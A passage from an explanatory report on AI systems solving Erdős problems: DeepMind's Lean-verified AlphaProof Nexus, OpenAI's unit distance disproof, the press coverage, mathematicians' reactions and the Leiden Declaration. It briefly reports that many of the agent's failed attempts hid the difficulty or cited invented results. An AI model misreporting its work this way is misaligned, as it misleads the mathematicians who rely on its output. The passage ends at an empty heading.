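Once Lean had accepted a proof, experts on DeepMind's team checked that the statement it proved matched the original problem. Mathematicians had to read the whole argument for OpenAI's unit distance result, but here they could concentrate on the statement. The experts weren't independent, but the team also posted most of the nine results in the discussion threads on Bloom's site, where anyone could object to the team's interpretation of a problem.

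Lean proofs are hard for most mathematicians to read, so six of the authors wrote versions in ordinary mathematical prose. To help them, Henryk Michalewski provided drafts that an AI agent had generated. For part (ii) of problem 12, the agent had found several proofs, and the team wrote up the first. The writers seem to have translated the proofs without trying to simplify them much. For example, both write-ups for problem 12 keep the unnecessary step that rules out b + c = 2a.

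Lean doesn't check this prose. In the May version of the paper, the summary table misstates part (ii) of problem 741. It describes a set whose two halves always have sums with bounded gaps, but the result is that the two halves can never both have this property. The full write-up later in the paper states it correctly. The error doesn't affect the Lean proof, but a mathematician who read only the table would get the wrong theorem.

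### What collaborators said about failed attempts

Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the mathematicians they worked with found the agent's attempts helped them understand a problem better, even when the agent failed to prove the claim. They say this is because an unfinished Lean proof marks exactly which steps are missing. Lean has already checked the rest, so an expert can go straight to the gaps.

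This benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper doesn't quote the mathematicians, name them or say how many there were, and some of them may be among its authors. The claim became a little firmer in The Decoder, where Bastian wrote that mathematicians who had worked with the system "reported" the benefit, although readers have only the authors' word for it. In an article written when *Science* published the paper in October, 张佳欣 attributed the view to the team and said only that failed attempts might have this benefit. The article also reported some mathematicians' worry that heavy use of AI could weaken people's motivation to explore problems and understand proofs.

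The paper's closest example comes from graph theory. The graph reconstruction conjecture is that you can identify any network of at least three points from the collection of smaller networks made by removing one point at a time. With help from AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, the researchers formulated two variants for networks whose points fall into two groups and proposed a method for reconstructing these networks. The agent proved one variant under strong extra assumptions. It didn't prove that the full method works, but the researchers write that its partial proofs clarified the structure of the problem and led them to simpler versions of the conjectures.

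The paper describes no similar case among the 344 Erdős questions the agent failed to answer. Many of its best attempts hid the difficulty or cited invented results, so a mathematician would probably learn little from them. Failed attempts may be more useful to someone already working on the problem who can discuss it with the team than to someone reading through the failures from a large run.

### How far "autonomous" holds

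DeepMind's claim that the agent solved the Erdős problems autonomously is accurate if "autonomously" refers to the search for proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom use the word the same way for their own test, in which AI models work on problems that Bloom chose. Someone outside the field could easily think the system also found the problems itself or determined whether it had answered them.

After describing how Gemini and Lean pass a proof back and forth, Bastian writes, "Humans only step in at the very end to check the results." That is accurate for this loop but wrong for the project as a whole. People chose the Erdős problems and stated them in Lean before the agent started. They also stepped in partway through on problems 125 and 741(i), where they read the first proofs, changed the questions and had the agent try again.

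Aarhus University's article describes the human work better, because it mentions choosing problems and writing proofs as well as checking them. It also describes the system as "working autonomously over hours or days", which is consistent with Bérczi's role, since he worked before and after the search. But the article makes his part look larger than it was by leaving out the colleagues who shared that work. Neither article mentions the people who wrote the Lean statements of the Erdős problems, which the agent needed to work on them.

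Bastian's sentence is closest to true for the 44 OEIS proofs, because Gemini also selected and formalized those conjectures. But human reviewers still decided which proofs counted, and the paper doesn't report how many they rejected.

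## Press and social media coverage in May and June

Press coverage of AlphaProof Nexus began on Monday 25 May, four days after DeepMind posted the paper, and came mostly from technology sites and newsletters. Bastian's article in The Decoder appeared that day. *Google's AI solves math problems humans could not crack for 56 years* (Mudgal, 2026), on the Indian news app Inshorts, summarised a report by the broadcaster Times Now in three sentences. On 26 May the Chinese technology site IT之家 published *谷歌 AI 框架 AlphaProof Nexus 攻克 2 道悬置 56 年数学难题* (故渊, 2026), which led with two problems that had been open for 56 years. The AI newsletter The Rundown AI made AlphaProof Nexus the top story of an issue that week.

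Large international newspapers and science magazines seem not to have covered AlphaProof Nexus in May or June, though the technology press did. Seven searches for the system's name, five of the web and two of news sites, found no reports from them. Only New Scientist was searched separately, so the searches could easily have missed a paywalled article elsewhere or one that referred only to "Google's AI".

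Axios' *Demis Hassabis pushes AGI urgency* (2026), a newsletter sent out on 26 May, did not mention AlphaProof Nexus, although it opened with an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and followed it with an item on AI and mathematics. That item covered Axiom Math, a startup whose system also writes proofs in Lean, and reported that five journals had accepted Axiom's proofs alongside articles written by people. It also mentioned OpenAI's unit distance result and another startup, Harmonic. The item was an exclusive based on Axiom's own news, which may be why it left out AlphaProof Nexus.

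OpenAI's result was still getting coverage in June. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) appeared on 1 June, and Hulick's article in Science News followed a week later. A single famous problem is easier to write about than nine obscure ones. OpenAI had also shown its proof to several mathematicians in advance and published their reactions, so reporters had experts to quote. Neither Bastian nor The Rundown AI quotes anyone outside DeepMind on its nine proofs. Bastian does quote two leading mathematicians, Tim Gowers and Terence Tao, but on other AI results.

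### Measured and excited reports

Bastian's report was the most careful of the early ones. He states in his first sentence that the system solved nine of 353 problems, then explains the four agents and reports that the simplest one also proved all nine. He adds that the agents inherit the unreliability of the language models they use. Near the end he recalls Tao's earlier warning that AI succeeds on only one to two percent of Erdős problems, mostly the easier ones, and he thinks DeepMind's result matches this almost exactly. The comparison makes clear that the system usually fails, although its 2.5% success rate is a little higher than Tao's range and covers only questions that someone had already written in Lean.

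Other writers were much more excited. The Chinese technology site 36Kr reported a "mathematical singularity". traeai's *AlphaProof Nexus* (2026), a page on an AI news aggregator, lists a Chinese article with a headline warning that few bounties are left for human mathematicians. They were far from running out of problems, since Bloom's catalogue still had 652 unsolved ones in August. Karanjkar put "AGI 2029" in the full title of *DeepMind AlphaProof Nexus*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at all kinds of thinking.

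The Rundown AI was less dramatic but told readers that Erdős problems are "considered some of the hardest unsolved questions in math", which is true of only a few of them.

### Nine solved or 344 unsolved

The paper's abstract included the figure of 353 from the first version, so anyone who covered the paper could have passed it on. The YouTube channel Two Minute Papers did, according to *DeepMind AlphaProof Nexus* (2026), a summary of its video that a language model wrote. Some of the written reports left it out:

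| Account | Date | Emphasis in the title | Mentions the 353? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian | 25 May | Decades-old problems, a few hundred dollars | Yes |
| Mudgal | 25 May | 56 years | No |
| 故渊 | 26 May | Two problems, 56 years | Yes |
| The Rundown AI | Week of 25 May | Nine unsolved problems | No |
| Two Minute Papers | By 6 June | A "strange new way to think" | Yes |

Mudgal left out the total of 353 problems, so readers couldn't tell that the system had solved only about one in 40. She had just a few lines, but the number would have fitted. She did write that the researchers "claimed" the results, which was more cautious than most headlines.

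Reporting the result as a failure rate can also mislead. The agent gave no answer to 344 of the 353 questions, or 97.5%, because Lean wouldn't accept an unfinished proof, but a reader could easily think that 97.5% of its answers were wrong. The failure rate is also unusual because, as far as the maintainers of the collection knew, nobody else had solved these questions either. The figure is most useful for judging how often the system would help with an open problem, and it suggests a discouragingly low rate.

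traeai got the rate slightly wrong, reporting nine successes out of 350 and a success rate of 2.6%. Someone had probably rounded 353 down before doing the division. The error is tiny, but the page offers readers a continuously updated record of the system, and they would have no reason to check.

### "56 years"

The abstract doesn't mention 56 years, so reporters must have found the figure in the body of the paper or in something its authors had posted. The figure soon became the most popular detail. Reports usually said that the system solved two problems open for 56 years, which is close to the paper's own wording but counts the two parts of problem 12 separately. "Decades-old", the phrase in Bastian's headline, describes the whole group better, because five of the nine items are 32 years old or younger.

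Mudgal's headline goes further, because "could not crack for 56 years" suggests that mathematicians had been trying all that time. Some had worked on problem 12, but they had missed the minor change to the 1970 construction that would have settled both parts, so the problem had hardly withstood decades of sustained effort.

### "A few hundred dollars"

According to the abstract, the agent resolved 9 of 353 problems "at the per-problem cost of a few hundred dollars". This could mean the cost of each problem attempted or of each problem solved. The Rundown AI wrote that each problem cost a few hundred dollars to solve. *DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Open Erdős Problems Using Formal Verification* (2026), a blog post from 25 May, also gives the cost "per solution". Bastian's headline, read literally, suggests that a few hundred dollars paid for all the solutions together, though his article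 gives the cost per problem.

A few hundred dollars fairly describes what the agent spent on a problem it solved. At $300 an attempt, though, each proof would have cost nearly $12,000 with the failures included. A mathematician who spent a few hundred dollars on one open problem of the same kind would have roughly a one in 40 chance of getting a proof.

A research result would still be cheap at $12,000, so the corrected figure doesn't make the achievement much less impressive. But a university department could work through its list of open questions at a few hundred dollars per solution, while at $12,000 it would have to choose which ones to fund.

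The most striking posts combined the problem's age with the price of solving it. One post on X, which traeai copied, describes a problem from 1970 that nobody could solve for 56 years until an AI agent proved it for a few hundred dollars. The post concludes that the system is doing real mathematical research, not exercises. That conclusion is reasonable, but the 56 years are only the time since Erdős and Sárközy asked the question, and the dollars are the computing bill for one successful search. Nobody knows how many hours mathematicians spent on the problem, so the two figures can't be used to compare their costs with the AI's.

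### What Lean can't replace

The blog post of 25 May also contains the most serious mistake in the coverage. It correctly says that Lean rejects faulty proofs, but adds that this eliminates "the need for human peer review". Someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem. On problem 741(i), correcting the statement reversed the answer.

Bastian quotes a much more modest claim from the paper, that formal checking can filter out proofs that don't deserve human review. This keeps experts from wasting time on broken arguments.

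At least one article also wrongly described AlphaProof Nexus as immune to the embarrassment OpenAI suffered in October 2025 over its ten "solved" problems. Lean has no record of what mathematicians have published, so it accepts proofs of old theorems as well as new ones.

The Rundown AI made two smaller errors. It placed the nine problems in "combinatorics and graph theory", but none of them is about graphs. Most are about sets of whole numbers, and the graph theory in the paper is separate work. It also reported that the agent could not solve problems that needed new mathematical constructions. The limit given in the paper is for problems that need extensive new theory, and the agent's answer to problem 12 was a new construction.

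Errors like these can spread because some sites work from newsletters and never open the paper. One site that relied on The Rundown AI told its readers that the system's name and the number of problems were unconfirmed and that a preprint was reportedly on its way. The preprint, which gave both the name and the number, had been online since 21 May. The site was right to be wary of a single newsletter, but it could have confirmed both details for its readers by searching for the paper's title.

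### Posts, forums and a video

The DeepMind team announced the results on X. Pushmeet Kohli, a senior DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the paper, wrote that he was "thrilled" to share the system and listed what it had solved. He described the questions as "open formal math problems", but most reports left out the word "formal". Another member of the team hoped this kind of proof search would become a collaborator in mathematical discovery.

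Archived copies show 7.5 million views for OpenAI's announcement and only thousands for these posts by the DeepMind team. The gap is so large that OpenAI's result almost certainly got more attention on X, but its exact size means little. View counts depend partly on when the copy was saved, and OpenAI posted from a company account with a huge following, while the DeepMind posts came from individual researchers. A view also means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, so the counts don't measure how many people read either paper, believed the result or knew enough to judge it.

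Two submissions to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, had drawn almost no response when copies of their pages were saved. The paper by Tsoukalas and colleagues had two points and no comments on 25 May. Submissions start with one point, so one other person had voted for it. Bastian's article had one point and no comments on 30 May. Hacker News is a poor measure of interest in any one story, because most submissions drop out of view within hours and the same story can become popular when someone else posts it.

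Two Minute Papers took the result more seriously than most of the written coverage. The summary of its video, dated 6 June, reports the 97.5% failure rate but still calls the result "incredibly good". The video also notes that DeepMind tested only the problems that were easier to formalize, about 350 of some 1,200, and that smaller AI models solved none of the nine. Mudgal and The Rundown AI mention neither limitation.

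The presenter also responds to the complaint that AI solutions aren't fundamentally new. He points to the pace of progress, from a model that struggled with addition four years earlier to olympiad gold medals and then open research problems. This is a good reason to expect better results later, and OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs in October suggests that he was right about the pace. But his argument doesn't address the complaint, which is about the ideas in existing proofs.

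The video seems to misexplain why the system worked. According to the summary, the core innovation is a "tournament" in which a cheaper model ranks unfinished proofs, and the lesson is to build better systems around existing models instead of concentrating on smarter models. DeepMind's comparison supports nearly the opposite conclusion. The simplest agent, which also proved all nine, has no tournament, and the paper predicts that simple loops will replace specialized systems as language models improve. Bastian, working from the same paper, explained this correctly. The video's presenter may have covered it in a part that the summary leaves out.

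### Hassabis on Erdős problems

On the day the press coverage began, a remark by Hassabis was circulating on X. The researcher Valerio Capraro praised him for finally admitting that AGI is far off, and quoted him as saying that today's systems are nowhere near it, however many Erdős problems they solve. Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, shared the post and added that it created problems for Kevin Roose, a technology journalist who thinks AGI is near (Marcus, 2026). At least one article on AlphaProof Nexus went further, reporting that Hassabis had made a point of saying that the new work wasn't AGI.

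Hassabis did say that it "doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve", but he said it four months before the paper, in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Kantrowitz (2026) published the interview on 29 January in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. Hassabis had just defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, including the creativity to invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, and he said current systems were nowhere near that. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reported similar comments from the same week.

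He argued that solving a conjecture is much easier than coming up with a breakthrough conjecture. He wasn't commenting on the nine proofs, but the argument applies to them too, since people posed all the questions. By May he was more optimistic about AGI, so anyone who read the January quotation as news would have thought him more sceptical than he was. In January he had put AGI five to ten years away, but in the interview with Axios he gave 2030 as his central estimate and called 2029 possible. Semafor reported that two days before the paper appeared, he told the audience at Google's developer conference that "we're at the foothills of the singularity".

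Karanjkar made the reverse mistake. In his post, he states that the nine proofs and Hassabis's new forecast are connected. Hassabis may well have known about the proofs by then, but in the Axios interview he attributed his optimism to AI agents and tools that make programmers more productive, and didn't mention mathematics.

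## OpenAI's unit distance result and the mathematicians' response

In 1946, Erdős asked the question behind OpenAI's result. If you place n points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? With neighboring points one unit apart, nine points in a row give 8 such pairs, a three-by-three grid gives 12, and a large square grid of n points gives about 2n.

You can get more pairs one unit apart by shrinking the grid's spacing. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, a point still has four partners five steps away along its row and column. It also has eight new ones, because 3² + 4² = 5², so a point three steps across and four steps up is exactly one unit away. With a spacing of 1/√65, the total rises to 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². These examples come from Understanding AI's 28 May explainer, *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*.

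Erdős matched the spacing to the number of points and got n^(1+C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, with an upper limit of n^(1+o(1)), but he could only prove one of order n^(3/2). Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered it to n^(4/3) in 1984, and nobody has improved that exponent since.

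For infinitely many n, OpenAI's model constructed n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Erdős's conjectured exponent exceeds 1 only by a term that shrinks to zero as n grows, so any fixed δ disproves the conjecture. The model's proof gave no value for δ. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, with δ about 6 × 10^−38. Will Sawin of Princeton, one of that paper's nine authors, tightened every step and raised δ to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

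### What 0.014 means in numbers

The factor n^0.014 is about 1.2 when n is a million and about 25 when n is 10^100. With δ at 6 × 10^−38, the factor wouldn't reach 2 until n had about 5 × 10^36 digits.

These factors compare the number of pairs with the number of points, and Erdős's grid does far better at both sizes. On a 1,000-by-1,000 grid with a spacing of 1/√32,045, every point at least 179 steps from the edges has 64 partners, and points nearer the edges have fewer. The whole grid has roughly 25 million pairs, while n^1.014 is 1.2 million. At 10^100 points, a well-chosen grid gives most points trillions of partners. By a rough estimate, Sawin's bound overtakes the grid only when n has about 10^21 digits. The result is therefore of no use for arranging actual points, but Erdős's conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit.

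Other people soon raised the exponent further. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, an online table of bounds, lists arguments posted by about 25 May for exponents up to 1.0358, some of them worked out with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. According to the same table, Sawin's paper shows that this kind of method can't exceed about 1.243, which is short of the upper bound of 4/3. The sudden interest in the problem led Senger (2026) to release *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* on 27 May. It describes an attempt to lower that bound that he had been stuck on for years.

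### From Gaussian integers to number fields

A Gaussian integer is a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Plotted in the plane, the Gaussian integers form a square grid. Some ordinary primes split into two factors among the Gaussian integers, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a grid point at distance √65 from the centre. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. There are four such products, and rotating each by quarter turns gives all 16 grid points at that distance.

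Each extra prime that splits doubles the number of partners, but it also multiplies the squared distance by that prime, so the grid needs more points to contain the circle. The small primes soon run out, so Erdős's gain is slight.

A number field is a more general system of the same kind, made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the fractions. Its degree measures how much bigger it is than the fractions, and the Gaussian numbers have degree 2. In a field of high degree, a single ordinary prime can split into many factors, so one small prime offers many choices. Arul Shankar, a number theorist at Toronto and another of the nine authors, explains that Erdős kept the field fixed and used more and more primes, while the new proof keeps the primes fixed and uses bigger and bigger fields.

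The construction in Alon and colleagues works roughly as follows:

1. Take a suitable field of degree 2f. Its version of the whole numbers, after division by a fixed number, forms a regular lattice in a space with f coordinates, each of which is a plane.
2. Use the splitting primes to find many lattice points whose distance from the centre is exactly 1 in every coordinate at once.
3. Keep the lattice points inside a large box. Adding one of the points from step 2 to any point not too close to the edge gives another point in the box.
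4. Project the box onto one coordinate. Different lattice points land in different places, and steps of length 1 still have length 1.

The box contains at most B^f points, and the average number of partners is at least about A^f, where A and B stay the same as the field grows. If A is above 1, the average number of partners is at least a fixed power of the number of points. That power, log A / log B, is the δ in the theorem.

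The hard part is keeping A above 1. In these fields, a choice of factors doesn't always multiply out to an actual number. The proof sorts the choices into classes and uses the largest class, where dividing one choice by another does give a number. If there are too many classes, or if the lattice points are too thinly spread, the advantage disappears. Work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich in the 1960s provides an infinite tower of fields that avoids both problems.

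The model's proof used many primes once each. After reading it, Sawin saw that one prime used many times would be enough, and the simplified version uses the prime 101. He also explained why people might have missed the idea. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose one richer field and take larger and larger regions of it. This gives Erdős's bound again for any field, so the calculation gives no reason to expect bigger fields to help.

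### The nine mathematicians' judgements

All nine authors accepted the proof, and most praised it. Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist at Princeton, called it "an outstanding achievement" and believed that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals, "without any hesitation". Daniel Litt of Toronto wrote that it was the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself and not only as a sign of what was coming. Shankar thought it showed that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through.

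Gowers was less sure that the idea was deep. When he first heard the news on a video call, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent that evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved the next morning to learn that it was a disproof. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky.

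Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. A later one, which Sawin supplied, would be to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guessed that the list would be fairly short. He thought Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated work on a related Erdős problem, about how few different distances n points can have, would need a longer one.

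Gowers admitted that he was "speculating wildly", but one later finding supports him. According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Xiao Ma got GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, to disprove the conjecture after a small hint. Still, Gowers didn't find his own argument very reassuring, because he expected AI to soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

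Thomas Bloom had already put the problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems on 16 April, which he wrote to correct people who had seen AI solve some easy ones and assumed that all Erdős problems were trivial. The disproof surprised and impressed him, but slightly less once he learnt that it was a counterexample, and less again when he saw that it generalized Erdős's own grid.

Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem, and answered "a moderated yes". It shows that number theory is much more relevant to such questions than anyone had suspected. But it contains no powerful new geometric tools or structural results, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required, and he thought some people in the field might be disappointed by how little they could learn from it.

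Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that Bloom, Sawin and colleagues then used similar techniques to settle the sum-product conjecture, which Erdős had posed in the 1970s. Bloom, who had already thought about the problem quite a bit, said that people try harder once they know something might be possible.

### Could people have found it?

Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, another of the nine, believed that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent reading the AI's. But nobody had a reason to bring them together, since most people believed the conjecture. Bloom similarly listed what a human would have needed to find one: time to work on the problem, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, confidence that other number fields could help, and a good knowledge of class field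 theory, the branch of number theory that supplies the towers.

However, some mathematicians had looked for counterexamples. Jacob Tsimerman of Toronto had briefly tried to build one from number fields of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but found that a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. The AI Vaults' *The 80-Year-Old Math Problem an AI Just Broke, Explained* reports that József Solymosi, an expert on the problem, said several specialists had tried to construct counterexamples over the years. So the belief that Erdős was right can't fully explain why nobody had found one. Tsimerman's experience suggests that the model succeeded partly because it continued through long, unpromising calculations.

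Wood's claim is hard to test now that everyone has seen the answer. Tsimerman warned that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

### How OpenAI gathered the comments

OpenAI privately asked the mathematicians to check the proof. They then wrote up their reactions without the company's direct involvement, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, and OpenAI linked to their paper in its announcement. The model had produced its answer only about two weeks earlier, so they had little time.

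The nine authors published a complete version of the proof under their own names, which was a good way to establish that it is correct. It takes only a few pages for readers who know some graduate-level number theory, and they can check it without trusting OpenAI or the model.

It was less useful for finding out what mathematicians in general thought. OpenAI chose whom to ask, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone declined or whether others would have been less enthusiastic. Several of the nine were included for their knowledge of number theory. Shankar and Wood had never come across the problem, and Litt barely knew it. Gowers knew the problem but wrote that he lacked the number theory to assess the proof in detail. Alon's and Bloom's opinions therefore deserve the most weight on what the result means for geometry.

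There is little sign that OpenAI influenced what the mathematicians wrote. Bloom had publicly called OpenAI's October 2025 claim about ten Erdős problems a "dramatic misrepresentation", and Wood's comments consist largely of warnings. OpenAI was more selective in its announcement. It quoted Bloom's "moderated yes" in full in the main text but stopped just before the paragraph about disappointment.

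The nine also couldn't confirm how the model had found the proof. The file they call the "AI proof" is the model's output from a single attempt, which people then made more readable with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Outside experts had seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning, not the original output. The nine could vouch for the mathematics, but they had to rely on OpenAI's claim that nobody had guided the model's search.

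Wood also pointed out that a single success doesn't show how often AI's claimed proofs have been wrong. OpenAI published a chart of the model's success rate on this problem. With the most computing power shown, the model succeeds about half the time, so this success is unlikely to have been luck. The chart doesn't show how the model did on the other Erdős problems OpenAI tried.

### Opinions from people OpenAI hadn't asked

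Mathematicians who had no part in the announcement were also impressed. In the Mathematical Association of America's column *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*, Keith Devlin called the result a real discovery that a leading journal would publish if a person had made it. Lee (2026), a mathematician at Monash University, described it as "no mere curiosity" in *An AI solution to an 80‑year‑old problem has shocked mathematicians*.

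*Two Erdos Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), a 24 May post on the blog Computational Complexity, was more reserved. Its author noted that the problem was well known and the proof readable, but found a counterexample less impressive than a proof would have been. He thought the result might turn out to be a "perfect storm", in which a widely believed conjecture was false and the mathematics needed to disprove it already existed. OpenAI's later results make that look much less likely.

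The post also discusses whether the proof was AI-generated or only AI-assisted. Gary Marcus argued for "assisted". The blogger chose "generated" because he trusted Alon and his co-authors, although they hadn't watched the model work. Devlin and Lee relied on the same group. Devlin named Gowers among those who had confirmed the proof, and Lee quoted Litt. Their agreement shows that people outside OpenAI's circle accepted the result, but it adds little evidence about the proof itself.

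After the announcement, Sawin told Gizmodo that people hadn't come up with the idea but could have. He said the AI hadn't solved "an impossible math problem", but that the result was "not nothing".

### Checking, credit and access

The most serious criticism in the companion paper concerns credit. The proof depends on ideas in earlier work by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna, but Wood found that the AI's paper didn't reference such work properly. When people leave out a source, their colleagues can assume they didn't know it, but a model has in some sense read everything. Wood told Scientific American that the omission would be "professional malpractice" in a person who knew the earlier results.

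Victor Wang, another of the nine, asked whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had expected an AI to turn their papers into headlines with large financial consequences. Mathematicians post their work online for anyone to read, and he wondered whether they all meant "anyone" to include AI companies.

Checking went smoothly this time, but Wang thought fewer people might have volunteered to check a longer argument. Wood expected that it would often be easier for AI to convince people it had a proof than to produce a correct one, and she thought mathematicians weren't ready for this. Formal proofs in Lean would remove much of that danger, but in Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), the mathematician and writer David Bessis complains that people often can't follow such proofs and so learn little from them.

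The third worry was access. OpenAI hadn't released the model, so nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment with it. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist and historian of computing at Leiden University, told the *New York Times* that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing resources. That was slightly overstated, since the company had published an abridged chain of thought and the success-rate chart.

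### The Leiden Declaration

On 2 June Ochigame and 15 other researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). It warns that AI can produce convincing but false proofs, that models often fail to cite the work they draw on, and that companies announce results in press releases before other mathematicians can evaluate them. It also warns that researchers may start choosing questions because they suit machines, not because experts consider them important.

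The declaration calls on mathematicians to disclose the AI tools they use, find and credit the sources behind an AI's ideas, and take full responsibility for what they publish. It urges mathematical organizations to insist on peer review and to support research laboratories that are independent of industry. Its advice to governments is "Don't believe the hype". It doesn't call for a ban on AI.

News reports connected the declaration with OpenAI's announcement two weeks earlier, and Scientific American opened its report with the unit distance result. A press text on Silicon Reckoner, the newsletter of co-author Michael Harris, also made the connection, citing the disproof as an example of a result that raises "deep worries about closed access". But the group had been working on the declaration for eight months, following a conference at Leiden in September 2025. OpenAI's result can't have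 been the reason for writing it, though it brought the declaration more attention and a timely example.

The International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medals, endorsed the declaration, and 4,445 people had signed it by late November. Anyone can sign, and the total includes people who aren't mathematicians. The most recent names include an astrophysicist and a professor at a medical school. Signing doesn't imply a low opinion of the unit distance proof. Wood praised the argument highly and shared several of the declaration's concerns. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, writes that both optimists and pessimists worry about publicity that distorts the purpose of mathematics, which is to expand human understanding.

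### Mentions of AlphaProof Nexus

The companion paper doesn't mention AlphaProof Nexus, but it was written before DeepMind posted its paper. The declaration doesn't mention either company's result. Its warnings about press releases and secrecy fit OpenAI's announcement better, but its warning about choosing questions that suit machines applies at least as well to AlphaProof Nexus, which needs its problems stated in Lean.

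Most of the later articles, including the Computational Complexity post, Devlin's column and the Smithsonian article, didn't mention the nine proofs. Physics World wrote on 29 May that AI had produced two significant solutions to Erdős problems in the past month: the unit distance disproof and the solution to problem 1196, which Liam Price, an amateur, got by giving the statement to GPT-5.4 Pro. Understanding AI mentioned that Google's system had solved nine open problems but didn't name the system, and called OpenAI's problem the more impressive.

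## How the two results were compared

The simplest comparison was a score of "nine to one" for DeepMind over OpenAI, reported in AgentUpdate's *Google Tops OpenAI*, a short news item on a site about AI agents. The score apparently came from the newsletter The Rundown AI. *Nine vs. One*, an article on another small site, Tech Jacks Solutions, names the newsletter as the source, and AgentUpdate repeats the newsletter's mistake of placing the nine problems in combinatorics and graph theory.

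Tech Jacks Solutions called the score misleading, arguing that Erdős's questions range from elementary to extremely deep, so the nine solved could all be easy or all be hard. It thought the unit distance result revealed more about an AI's ability than nine results of unknown difficulty. The article contains errors, such as saying that OpenAI's model wrote its disproof in a formal language, but the objection doesn't depend on them.

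AgentUpdate also reminded readers of OpenAI's withdrawn claim about ten Erdős problems. According to Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem*, company representatives had also claimed progress on 11 more, and one representative, Sébastien Bubeck, later deleted his post. This history was a good reason to be suspicious of an OpenAI announcement, but outside mathematicians had checked the new proof before the company published it.

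### What the count leaves out

The nine results come from only seven catalogue entries, so the total depends on what is counted. In September, Adamczewski and Bloom considered four of the seven entries unambiguously resolved: 26, 125, 152 and 846. They include 26 because the agent disproved a weaker conjecture than the original, which is a stronger result than disproving the original. Bloom's site also marks 741 as solved, though the lower-density version is still open. The total could therefore be nine, seven, five or four, or 53 with the OEIS conjectures included.

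OpenAI's "one" is just as arbitrary, because it covers only the result the company announced that week. DeepMind's paper credits an internal OpenAI model with independently finding the answer to Erdős problem 846. People outside OpenAI had also solved Erdős problems with its public models. According to Quanta Magazine, for example, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728 in January.

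A count of solved problems also gives every problem the same weight. Erdős offered $300 for the unit distance problem in 1982 and had raised the prize to $500 by 1995. Bloom's site lists 14 places where Erdős wrote about it. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* contrasts this problem with the roughly 50 Erdős problems that people and AI systems had solved in early 2026. Several of those were no harder than challenging homework exercises.

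Even two questions with the same catalogue number can differ a lot. DeepMind's agent answered one question in problem 138 by proving a result about the differences between van der Waerden numbers. Three months later, Bloom included another question from the same entry, which was still open, among the 68 unsolved problems he considered significant and difficult.

To judge whether a method works more than once, you need to know how many problems it was tried on as well as how many it solved. DeepMind's agent solved about one in 39 of the questions it tried. If OpenAI had tried its model on 39 problems and solved only this one, the two success rates would be about the same.

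### The Decoder's comparison

Bastian compared the methods instead of the totals. He thought the unit distance disproof and earlier solutions with GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 were in some ways more impressive than AlphaProof Nexus's results, because OpenAI's language model had to work through the entire argument in prose without Lean checking each step. He called AlphaProof Nexus more systematic and scalable, and saw it as an attempt to build a reliable tool for everyday research. He noted that OpenAI could add Lean to its own system but was more interested in testing what a language model could do by itself.

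OpenAI's model had some help. In the OpenAI Podcast's *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, three of the company's researchers said it ran in an ordinary ChatGPT setup, where it could visit websites and run Python. One of them didn't think it had written any code. When it went online, it first looked up "unit" in the Cambridge dictionary. The researchers didn't say what else it read, which would be useful to know because the proof draws heavily on published number theory.

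### Does a checker make the proof less impressive?

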